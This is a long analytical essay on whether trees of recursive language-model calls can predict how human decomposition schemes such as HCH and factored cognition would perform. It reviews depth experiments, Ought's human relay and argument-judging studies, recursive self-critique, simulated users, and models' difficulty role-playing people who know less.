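The clearest benefit from depth is GPT-5's rise from 58 to 76 on OOLONG-Pairs. Higher spending is unlikely to explain the rise, since the average cost per question was 33 cents at depth 1 and 39 cents at depth 3. But the task has only 20 questions, and the researchers created it themselves. The tree also uses two different models, with GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini below.

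Small trees predicted larger ones badly here. On OOLONG, both models improved from depth 0 to depth 1. At depth 2, GPT-5's score stayed about the same, while Qwen3-Coder's dropped from 48 to 26. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder gained nothing from the first level and 23 points from the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses mainly to syntax errors in the code it wrote. At depth 1 only the top call writes code, but at depth 2 the calls below it do too, and they can make the same kind of error. The depth-1 runs hadn't tested how well those lower calls could write code.

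The model chose the splits, but people still influenced them. Examples in the prompt improved GPT-5's first attempt at splitting a question, even when the examples were about an unrelated task. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks unless it was warned against making too many.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a person's advice on splitting problems helps. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% in a single call, 50.6% when it chose its own splits at depth 1, and 65.6% when the prompt included hints on how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, choosing its own splits reduced the score from 26% to 5.6%, and the hints raised it to 32%. The workers could evidently do much of the mathematics once someone had told the model how to divide it.

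Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a phrase hidden in a long text, which both models did perfectly in a single call. DeepSeek's score fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while Kimi's fell to 90% at both depths. On OOLONG, DeepSeek scored 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2, and Kimi scored 60% and 55%. Neither model did better at depth 2 than at depth 1 on either task.

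Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so a drop from 85% to 70% amounts to three questions, too few to show how much the second level hurts. The single-call baseline on OOLONG also exaggerates the tree's benefit. DeepSeek scored 0% there, but Wang found that the model had worked out the answers and then written them in the wrong format.

In an especially odd failure at depth 2, DeepSeek was asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text and instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang attributes this to deep recursion weakening the model's grounding in the source text. Another possible explanation is that a worker received the question without the passage, in which case it might well have answered this way.

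### What deep recursion could compute

There are theoretical reasons to expect deep trees to do things that shallow ones cannot. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) consider a model that can see only S tokens of text at a time, where S is at least the length of the input. The model can call itself on a subproblem and receive the answer without the reasoning behind it.

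A tree with a fixed number of levels can provably solve any problem that an ordinary computer could solve with about S units of memory. This is no more than one worker could do by regularly summarising its notes and deleting the rest. With unlimited depth, the tree can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps, a number that can grow exponentially with S. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that unlimited depth lets the tree solve more problems.

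The proof makes the tree imitate a computer. To find out what a memory location holds after a million steps, a worker asks about the computer's state one step earlier, the next worker asks about the step before that, and so on back to the start. Each worker needs only the original input, a step number and a memory location. These numbers are short even when the computation is enormous, since a trillion has only 13 digits. But the tree may need exponentially many levels, and workers may answer the same subquestion many times.

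So the failure of a tree with two or three levels doesn't show that a deeper one must fail. But the theorem also doesn't imply that adding a level to an existing tree will help. It assumes that the decomposition follows a program somebody already has and that every worker carries out its step exactly. It doesn't establish whether workers could work out how to split an unfamiliar problem.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes can build up as a tree gets deeper, but answer that a single long chain of reasoning has the same weakness, and that a worker's confused notes at least disappear when it returns its answer. The wrong answer still goes up the tree. If errors were independent, voting could in principle control them even in long computations, since by the formula of Meyerson and colleagues, the vote lead required for 2^S steps grows only in proportion to S. But if the workers share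 a blind spot, a computation of that length will almost certainly include a step affected by it.

In their experiments, a program chose the decomposition. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network to decide who wins a Go position on a 4 × 4 board by copying an exact solver's search. The network reproduced the complete search for 91.8% of new positions drawn from the same range as its training. When they trained it only on shorter searches and tested it on longer ones, it reproduced 38.5%. Networks that kept the search in a single context reproduced only 1.0% and 5.6% of the longer searches. Recursion therefore helped extend a procedure to larger problems, but success on small searches still greatly overstated success on large ones.

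Many of the errors did not change the final answer. On positions like those in training, all three networks named the right winner at least 96% of the time, but the two without recursion reproduced the full search in fewer than three-quarters of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, a network can often be right without following the search. Anyone who measures only final answers in small trees may therefore overestimate how well the workers will follow the procedure in larger ones.

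### Would a good prompt have done as well?

In a 2023 online discussion about language-model agents, one participant objected that there were no known tasks, except perhaps contrived ones, where giving subproblems to separate processes worked better than a well-written prompt. Another saw about a 50% chance that splitting a task among workers who cannot see the whole task would eventually help as much as chain of thought.

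EleutherAI's nested sums support the objection, since one call with good examples produced the whole gain. The results on branched functions don't show whether the objection holds, because the comparison was with an immediate answer. A fairer comparison would have been with a single call that wrote out every function value in order.

Prompting alone would not have solved the 20-disk puzzle, at least with the models that had failed beyond six disks. But the Tower of Hanoi is close to what the objection means by a contrived task, because a few lines of code can solve it. The experiment does show that splitting a task into small steps makes it possible to check each step by voting, which is not possible when a model produces the whole solution from one prompt.

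Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored close to zero in a single call and 43.9 with code but no further calls, so it needed the tree to reach 76. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent that can keep the text in a file, scored 6.5. On the document search, though, OpenCode, a coding agent built on GPT-5, scored 94 without this kind of recursion, slightly more than the best tree. With Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, every setup that called other models did worse than the one that only wrote code.

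The objection is therefore strongest for tasks that one worker can take in at once. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on Wang's OOLONG questions in a single call, compared with 60% at depth 1. Those texts were at most half as long as the ones Zhang and colleagues used. Trees did better when the work involved more comparisons than one call could reliably make. Time-limited people in HCH would constantly face more work than one worker could reliably do, but for a different reason. A model can read a hundred pages in one call and lose track of the details, while a person with fifteen minutes wouldn't finish reading them.

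## When people and models run the same procedure, do the results agree?

Before language models were good enough to act as workers, Ought and researchers connected with it tested small decomposition procedures on people. Each participant had only a few minutes or saw only a small part of the material, much as a worker in a human tree would. The results were weak, and alignment researchers still disagree about what they imply for HCH.

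These results are hard to compare with those from model-run trees because the tasks were so different. The people worked on programming puzzles and film reviews, while the models did sums, moved disks and searched long documents. Finding out how much the kind of worker matters requires giving people and models the same procedure. Researchers have done this for criticising answers and for playing a customer, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs the same decomposition tree with both.

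### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

The LessWrong post *solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed over notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One player wrote in the comments that some problems came with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and that a few times it took the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier attempts. The player made the most progress when the notes described a self-contained task. One problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Debugging was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both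 the problem and the program.

The time limit matters a great deal when reading takes up most of it. If catching up takes eight minutes, tripling the limit from ten minutes to thirty gives each player 22 minutes for new work instead of two. Before anyone had played, a researcher in an online discussion predicted this kind of trouble for a puzzle about cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes. He or she expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as working alone, which meant over 1,500 players, and later said that half an hour per player would have been much more promising.

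A model can read ten pages in seconds, so the limit that held these players back would hardly affect it. The relay is therefore weak evidence of how models would do at the same task. Likewise, if a model-run tree works because each worker reads a long handoff, people with ten minutes may not be able to copy it.

One of the organisers thought the relay showed little about factored cognition in general, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the difficulty. The relay was also a chain without branches, and players could read the original problem, so it tested handoffs more than splitting up the problem. Some players started to work out better handoffs, and in at least one document they proposed that certain players should only tidy the notes for whoever came next.

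More explanation doesn't always help, though. The discussion under *solving math problems by relay* mentions research on how people pass on strategies for using a tool. Including a theory of why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

### Judging an argument piece by piece

Ought (2020) tested something closer to a tree. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

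The judges saw neither the review nor the whole argument. One judge might estimate how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations, while another estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all its subclaims were. At least four judges evaluated each step. Ought combined their estimates and accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought also tried two simpler versions. In one, the judges saw only the main claim, and in the other they saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

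| | Claim only | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining estimates separately for each version after seeing the data. For the version with subclaims, the best rule was roughly to reject a step if the most sceptical judge's estimate fell below 23%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy dropped to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

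Adding subclaims made almost no measurable difference. The judges got 33 of 51 claims right without subclaims and 34 of 49 right with them, though the version with subclaims used 4.5 times as many judgments. Ought acknowledges that the results don't show whether the two versions differ.

The experiment also can't measure the tree gain. The claim-only version confirmed that judges couldn't guess the answers, but measuring tree gain requires a judge who reads the whole review. Such a judge would probably have agreed with the experts most of the time, since the experts decided what was true by reading the review. A 5,000-character review takes perhaps five minutes to read, whereas the version with subclaims used about 32 judgments per claim. The experiment shows that people can sometimes judge a claim from its pieces, but it gives no reason to think they judge it better that way.

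Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which would be a serious problem in a larger tree. Suppose they accept each sound step independently and with the same probability. The arguments with subclaims had 4.2 steps on average, so judges who accepted 85% of sound steps would accept half of the sound arguments. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would work for more claims than these trees of depth 2. A depth-5 tree that branched at the same rate would have about 150 steps, and judges would have to accept 99.5% of sound steps to accept half of the sound arguments. Smaller steps might be easier to judge, but probably not by that much. A larger tree would need a rule that doesn't reject a claim because one step failed.

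Ought also examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted under one of the rules. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that some necessary evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But this evidence was spread across the text and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. This is a handoff loss, and it happened even though an expert who had read the whole review was looking for quotations to prevent it.

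Of twelve true claims that the judges rejected, eight failed partly because the experts who wrote the claims and arguments made mistakes. These experts had read everything and still often built poor trees. In a human tree, workers who hadn't read everything would have to do the splitting.

Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle. Ought expected larger trees, more kinds of evidence and better instructions to help. It doesn't seem to have published a later test of deeper trees with people.

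### Do weak results with people count against HCH?

In a 2022 online discussion, one critic argued that such results should surprise nobody who had worked in a company. Companies can make a lot of money by dividing up work well, yet they still struggle to do it. For example, a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together will usually write a worse one than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. In the critic's view, good ways to split a problem are scarce, and people rarely find new ones. Some problems do split well, as on production lines, but a hard research problem contains a great many subproblems, and a single one that people can't split may be enough to spoil the answer.

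Another participant replied that groups obviously accomplish things that individuals can't, and that nearly every startup sold for $100 million or more has over a hundred employees. The critic pointed out that a hundred people also work a hundred times as many hours. Factored cognition depends on whether a group can succeed when nobody does more than a small part. An engineer added that a team of ten can design a better device than one person, but only because its members constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. The engineer thought the project would fail if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time instead.

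That seems right as a reply to the argument from successful companies, since HCH is much more like the hundred hurried people than the team of ten. For the same reason, the struggles of ordinary companies are weak evidence against HCH.

One participant, who was sceptical of HCH overall but thought the critic too confident, asked why it wasn't enough that HCH's workers, unlike a company's, would share the same aims and work for free. The critic doubted that conflicts of interest, which economists often blame for waste in organisations, were the main problem, since even people who trust each other need a way to pass on what they know. Someone else gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They saved most of that time by letting people do as they liked and pay for each unit of infection risk.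 Everybody had been honest from the start, but the price let each person see how much a risk mattered to the others.

The sceptic who had raised the two advantages replied that working out such things may take a lot of labour, but HCH has unlimited labour. The critic thought extra labour wouldn't help if the person at the top asked the wrong question or couldn't tell a real expert from a convincing fake. Defenders suggested giving the original question to many teams, who would criticise each other and ask about anything unclear. This might work, but only if the workers notice what is missing. Ought's judges were bad at that, although they were untrained and couldn't ask questions.

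The critic also worried that a convincing but wrong argument could reach the top of a large tree even if every worker were honest, because workers send up the arguments they find convincing. A larger tree would also produce more such arguments.

The other side also argued from size. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions per worker, the trained model would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which might use strategies that no small group could. The critic answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone who expects a reversal at enormous sizes has to explain why. Neither side has much evidence. Even with the same model at every node, results at one level of recursion have poorly predicted results at two, so a relay of a few dozen people can't settle how 2¹⁰⁰ workers would perform.

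The critic did accept one reply, which was that HCH's designers could spend a year working out a careful protocol and teach it only once, because HCH uses the same worker at every node. A company has to teach its protocol to every employee. The relay players had no such protocol, and one defender suspected that they would have done much better if they had agreed on one beforehand. This is probably the most useful reply because researchers could test it with ordinary participants, as the critic thought they should.

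A failed experiment of this sort can be weak evidence against factored cognition. One of the defenders said Ought had chosen tests whose success would support a case for safety, rather than tests whose failure would rule factored cognition out. An example is having people with little time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they haven't read. Suppose such a test would succeed 10% of the time if people can factor hard problems in general, and 1% of the time if they can't. A success would then multiply the odds that they can by ten, while a failure would lower those odds by only about 9%.

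With these made-up numbers, ten independent failures would together reduce the odds by about 60%. But Ought ran only a few experiments, and they were not independent because they used similar kinds of participants and software. The experiments are mild evidence against human trees and much stronger evidence that splitting needs more preparation than these participants had.

### People and models criticising the same answers

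Critique requires one worker to judge what another has produced, as every worker above the leaves of a decomposition tree must do. It is not a decomposition tree, because the critic sees the whole question and answer, and nobody splits the task.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), researchers had two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, answer exam questions, criticise their own answers and then criticise the critiques. People evaluated the models' output in the same way. The researchers chose tasks on which the models did better than these people, to imitate supervising a more capable system.

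The table gives two sets of results for each of two Chinese exams, the mathematics paper of the university entrance exam and an English test for university students. The figures are percentages of correct judgments. The "before" column is the people's scores minus the reported gains.

| Exam | Model, before this critique | After the model's critique | After a person's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
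| Mathematics, first set | 46.1 | 47.7 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics, second set | 63.3 | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| English, first set | 52.3 | 61.7 | 59.4 |
| English, second set | 65.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

People improved on the earlier stage in all four cases. The model improved on it twice, did slightly worse once and matched it once, so the direction of the effect agreed in only two cases. The sizes of the effects didn't agree well either. On mathematics, the model gained 1.6 points in one case and lost 1.6 in the other, while people gained 7.0 and 5.5. An experimenter who had only the model's mathematics results might have decided that this round of critique was useless.

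The percentages look like fractions of 64 or 128 answers. If so, 1.6 points is one or two answers, and the smaller differences may be chance. The results cover only one method, so they don't show whether people and models would rank competing methods in the same order. Part of the gap may come from differences in what the people and the models knew. Even so, people added something that the models did not, on mathematics questions that the models answered better than the people did.

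### Real and simulated customers

The most extensive comparisons between people and models come from tests of customer-service agents. In the benchmark τ-bench, an AI agent has to follow a company's policy and use its software, for instance to change an order, while a language model plays the customer. The customer has information the agent needs and must pass it on in messages, so the test involves handoffs, although it isn't a decomposition tree either.

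*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated customers behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. Such differences can change how often the agent succeeds. The simulated customers also often rated the service more generously than the people did.

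*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the error in simulated scores changes direction with task difficulty, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. The study compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's online-shopping tasks. The simulations underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They therefore exaggerated the effect of difficulty, and an average over all the tasks could hide this because the two errors partly cancel. The simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The conversations also went wrong in different ways with simulated customers than with people, so they are a poor guide to where a system will fail for people.

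Replacing one simulated customer with another can matter about as much. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, cite a result from Seshadri's team in which an agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) explains that the choice has so much influence because the simulated user controls when the agent receives information and sometimes takes actions of its own. The benchmark scores the simulated user separately from the agent, which makes it easier to see which of them caused a failure. But it measures whether the user keeps to its assigned role, and a model can do that perfectly while behaving quite unlike a person. Other researchers have made simulated users more lifelike by building dedicated models instead of asking a general assistant to play the part.

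Like these customers, a worker in a tree who asks a subquestion has to decide what to pass on and whether to accept the answer. If models behave in trees as they do in customer service, they should lose less information in handoffs than people would, because their messages are fuller. But they should also catch fewer mistakes, because they object less and rate more generously. These differences have opposite effects on performance, so even if the analogy holds, it doesn't show whether a human tree would do better or worse than a model-run one.

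People are not especially sceptical either. For most steps in Ought's experiment, the judges' average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Dividing up a task can also lower the success rate even when the messages are full and cooperative. Yang and Shi mention a test on a later version of τ-bench, in which a model playing the customer controls some of the tools. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 18 points lower this way than when it controlled all the tools itself.

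Yang and Shi's own experiment comes closer to a tree. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model. One agent planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on policy. The researchers limited how much text the team could generate, based on how much the single agent had used. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the researchers' basic checks, and tied in the other. When GPT-4.1 played the customer in the tied comparison, the team scored 10 points higher than the single agent.

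In that comparison, whether dividing up the work helped depended on which model played the customer. Each comparison used 50 tasks, run three times, so 10 points is about five tasks, and chance may account for some of the change. But both customers were models from the same company, and a person differs from either of them far more than they differ from each other. All the conversations were simulated, so nobody knows whether the team would have helped real customers.

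## How does what a model already knows distort the prediction for human trees?

A language model has read more than any person could in a lifetime, so a tree of model calls starts with knowledge that a tree of people would have to find. Using the model tree to predict what people would achieve therefore usually gives an overestimate, but sometimes an underestimate.

### Recalled facts, recalled answers and familiar splits

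Suppose that deciding whether a patient can safely take two medicines together requires eight specialist facts, each supplied by a separate leaf worker. On the same simplified assumptions as in the family's tree, a tree of models that know each fact with probability 0.95 supplies all eight about 66% of the time. A tree of people who know each with probability 0.60 does so about 1.7% of the time. The two trees may have split the question equally well, and the whole difference comes from what the leaf workers already knew.

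Adding workers doesn't help HCH here, because every worker is the same person and knows the same facts. A tree of different people might do better, since one of them might be a pharmacist, but only if the right question reaches that person.

A model may also remember the answer to the whole question. The decomposition then contributes nothing, even if the tree runs to the end and every message looks sensible. Suppose a tree answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, but the model recalled 50 of those answers. It got only 20 of the other 50 questions right, or 40%, which is the relevant figure for people who have never seen the answers.

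Recall makes tree gain look smaller. If a single call recalls the same 50 answers and gets 10 of the others right, it scores 60%. The tree then gains 10 points on the full set of questions, but 20 points on the 50 without recalled answers. So the same test can overstate a human tree's accuracy and understate how much splitting the question helps.

An experimenter can falsify every subanswer sent to the worker at the top to check whether that worker is recalling the answer. If it still answers correctly, the tree did not produce that answer.

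Models have also read many examples of how to divide up a problem. For example, they often suggest the standard strategy for the Tower of Hanoi unprompted, while someone who has never seen the puzzle might spend fifteen minutes looking for one. This advantage is easier to pass on to people than eight specialist facts, because a good way of splitting a problem is usually short and applies to many questions. HCH's designers could teach the worker the standard ones beforehand, but that wouldn't help with problems nobody has yet worked out how to split.

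### What a person could do with an hour

People who lack a fact can look it up. If the person in the medicines example finds a missing fact 90% of the time, the chance of supplying each fact rises from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96. The chance of supplying all eight rises to 72%, slightly better than the model's chance from memory. Each leaf worker has only one fact to find, so the fifteen minutes Ought allows may well be enough.

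Ought lists tasks that people might want a system to do, including answering questions about a book and writing a research paper that substantially advances language processing. Most books take more than fifteen minutes to read. In an hour, a person might learn enough about an unfamiliar method to apply it to a simple case, but in HCH the next worker has to learn it again unless the first worker's notes are very good.

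People may also notice that a question is confused. If a subquestion in the family's tree asks for the fare on a railway line that closed years ago, the most useful reply is that there are no trains. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models assumed facts about things without checking that they existed, and often failed to flag unanswerable questions. Some of this research dates from 2023, so current models may do better. People aren't reliable at this either, since the judges of film-review arguments often overlooked missing evidence.

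A model-run tree without reference works can understate what people would achieve with an hour each, especially when the main obstacle is a missing fact they could easily look up.

### Could people who know little reach an insight together?

Nobody can look up something that hasn't been discovered yet. In an online exchange about Christiano's proposals, a critic imagined workers who start with only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and disappear when the day ends. The critic asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks using curvature information. The critic chose this method because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone without calculus to use it.

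The critic thought such workers could succeed only by following rules whose purpose none of them understood, like clerks carrying out a computer program by hand. Their good intentions would then provide little protection, because none of them would understand a harmful plan well enough to object to it.

Defenders of amplification replied that a tree can spread knowledge across many workers, for example by making each one responsible for a different condition that a theory must satisfy. The defenders argued that people can divide up anything they can write down formally, and that intuition mainly helps them reach conclusions faster. Speed doesn't matter in an imaginary tree of unlimited size, which could even replace a flash of insight by generating a vast number of ideas and checking each one.

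The defenders saw a risk that a search on that scale might turn up an idea that fools the workers who check it, so the tree would need a secure way of checking that can also be split into small tasks. They also saw that a skill learned through long practice may exist only in the brain of the person who learned it. The tree couldn't get such a skill by asking subquestions and would have to develop it again from scratch.

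Another participant thought that even a scientist with a week might have the same problem as the relay players, spending the whole week catching up on what the tree had found and having no time left to add anything.

A sceptic of HCH proposed a simple model of why long periods of thought matter. Suppose each answered question increases a worker's understanding by a fraction c of what the worker already understands. After t questions, understanding has grown by a factor of

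(1 + c)ᵗ.

If c is 10%, ten questions multiply understanding by 2.6 and a hundred multiply it by about 13,800. One person who thinks for years can keep building on earlier progress, but when a worker runs out of time after ten questions, the next worker inherits only what fits into the notes.

Real progress is much less regular than this, and a worker could ask the tree which question to ask next. But the formula shows why a worker's initial understanding matters. A model begins every call with everything it learned in training. If a model-run tree solves a calculus problem, that is very weak evidence that people who have never encountered calculus could solve it together.

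The LessWrong post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan* raises a similar problem about Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for results that seemed to come to him from nowhere. To "epistemically dominate" him, HCH would roughly have to know everything that a system reasoning like him would know. The post says that reasoning in explicit steps can verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them, but expresses doubt that such reasoning could have produced them.

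A commenter replied that the legend is misleading. Ramanujan said that as soon as he heard one puzzle, he knew the answer was a continued fraction. But the puzzle reduces to Pell's equation, a well-known type of problem closely linked to continued fractions, and the commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see this within a minute. Ramanujan also famously told G. H. Hardy that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. He had written this down years before, according to Berndt, a mathematician who proved all the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks.

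The commenter attributes the speed of insights like Ramanujan's to hundreds or thousands of hours spent on one area of mathematics. If so, the insights were less mysterious than they seemed, but HCH still has a problem, because a worker with fifteen minutes hasn't had those hours. Another commenter pointed out that even if HCH could work out how a system like Ramanujan reasons, this might take vastly more work than the reasoning itself. The post's doubt therefore seems reasonable for trees of any size that people could run, but for an unlimited tree both sides have only intuition.

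### Telling a model to know less

Model-run trees could help settle this argument only if the workers didn't already have the relevant insight. The easiest way to arrange that would be to tell a model to answer as someone who knows less. Researchers who use models to simulate survey participants and schoolchildren have tried this many times, with poor results.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had OpenAI's models play participants in four classic experiments, including one in which people estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. People's guesses normally vary widely, but on each of the ten questions, most of the participants simulated by one model gave exactly the right answer. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". The older models did not show it, and they suspected that training models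 to be truthful had caused it. In the other three experiments, larger models imitated people better than smaller ones.

Newer models still have this problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. Six language models, told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes, scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. The more capable of two Google Gemini models was further from the pupils than the other.

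Asking for worse answers didn't solve the problem. When Balog and Bakken told two models to act as below-average students, one largely ignored the instruction. Balog and Bakken also changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched the pupils', but the pattern of mistakes across questions still didn't match.

Limiting what the model could see worked better. In one version, the model read the text and wrote down at most four facts. A new call then answered every question from those notes, without seeing the text. In another version, the model saw each question first and wrote down at most two relevant facts. The table shows results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The last column shows how well each group's success rates on individual questions match the pupils', where 1 is a perfect match.

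| Who answered | Gap from the pupils' average score | Correlation with the pupils' success on each question |
|---|---|---|
| A separate group of real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Model told to act like a pupil | 28.5 points | 0.29 |
| Model with four facts from the text | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
| Model with two facts chosen for each question | 23.8 points | 0.45 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |

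With four facts, the model's average score came close to the pupils', but random guessing better predicted which questions the pupils would get wrong, probably because questions with more possible answers are harder for both pupils and guessers. Choosing facts for each question improved the match but left the model's average far above the pupils'. So neither version would be a good stand-in for a pupil in a tree, where it matters how many subquestions a worker gets wrong and which ones.

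Both versions also involve a small handoff, and restricting the message made the result more like a person's even though the model at each end was as capable as before. Keeping four facts at random worked about as well as keeping the four most important ones, so the improvement came mainly from the limit itself. This helps in designing model-run trees, because a message limit is easy to enforce, unlike an instruction to forget.

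A more detailed description of what the person knows may help. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated children with whom teachers practised lessons. Each simulated child had a profile listing what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. In 130 conversations where the simulation departed from its profile at least once, the most common departure was knowing or being able to do too much. This made up 37% to 67% of the departures, depending on the lesson.

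Xu and colleagues then repeated questions that had caused such lapses. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original simulation, lapsed again 62% of the time when it saw only the question, and 70% to 90% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation, depending on how the researchers presented it. In a science lesson, the rate was 22% without the conversation and 33% to 47% with it. Someone who tests a simulated worker on isolated questions may therefore overestimate how well it will stay in character in a tree, where subquestions often come with background and earlier answers.

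More capable models generally lapsed less often in these tests, the reverse of what happened with the Norwegian reading tests. This may be because stronger models follow a detailed profile better, while "a typical ten-year-old" doesn't specify which mistakes to make. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models both kinds of instruction. Having a model reason for longer didn't reliably reduce lapses, and in conversations it was associated with slightly more of them.

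Some researchers have stopped asking the model to role-play. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) proposes that the model should instead predict what a particular learner will answer next. The model then doesn't have to suppress its knowledge and can use it to work out the learner's likely mistake. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one real student's answers and tests it on other answers by the same student. Both approaches are closer to HCHᴾ, in which an algorithm predicts what a person would say, than to an ordinary model-run tree. Using them to predict a human tree would require records of people answering the kinds of subquestions that arise in such a tree.

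A simulated novice with a realistic score could still write unrealistic messages. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models reasoning as novices were more coherent, wordier and more focused on the solution than real learners, whose thoughts were often fragmentary and tentative. Coherent notes are easier for the next worker to continue from than a confused person's notes, so a tree of simulated novices would probably lose less in its handoffs than a tree of real novices.

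Researchers also need unfamiliar questions to judge whether any simulation works. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rose only from −3.9 to −3.8.

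This model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios but only 0.53 on the reworded ones. A researcher who had used only the published scenarios would have concluded that the model was an almost perfect substitute for people. The experiment tested moral judgment rather than factual knowledge, though, and newer models may be less likely to miss the changes.

### Taking the knowledge away

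An experimenter can choose material that a model can't know instead of asking it to ignore what it knows. The most direct way is to invent facts. Lee and colleagues did this to measure how well models ignore real knowledge. They paired each of 178 obscure supplements, household chemicals, brands and similar items with an invented item that had a similar name. Psyllium husk, for example, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". Models then rated both while playing people who, according to the prompt, had never heard of them.

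Two of the models were asked 96 times each whether they knew a real item, and they said no every time. But across all five models in the main test, real items with a good reputation scored an average of 0.32 points higher than their twins on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, but it shows that knowledge a model denies having can still influence its answer, so asking a worker in a tree what it knows is not enough to rule out that influence.

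Real items with a bad reputation scored about the same on average as their twins, because two effects cancelled out. They scored 0.36 points lower when the question was about a known hazard and 0.44 points higher when it was about a company or organisation. A tree's average score could hide the influence of prior knowledge in the same way.

In a decomposition experiment, researchers could invent a country and write a handbook of its railway fares, discounts and parking charges. Neither people nor models could recall the facts or the final answer, so both would have to get every figure from the handbook. But models would still know the usual ways to split up a comparison of travel costs. Invented names can also carry hints. Lee and colleagues found that models, without any instruction to play a part, rated invented twins of well-regarded items 0.79 points higher than invented twins of badly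 regarded ones.

Writing new questions about real facts is a much weaker control. Aher and colleagues wrote five of their ten estimation questions themselves, in case the models had seen the original experiment, but the simulated participants were just as implausibly accurate on those five.

Questions about real-world events after a model's training ended avoid this problem, provided the model can't search the internet. But many of the leaves would still require older facts, such as the distance between two cities. The people in the comparison might also have followed the event in the news, which would give them the advantage instead. And once a new model is trained on text about the event, the questions are no longer a fair test, so they can't be reused to compare one generation of models with the next.

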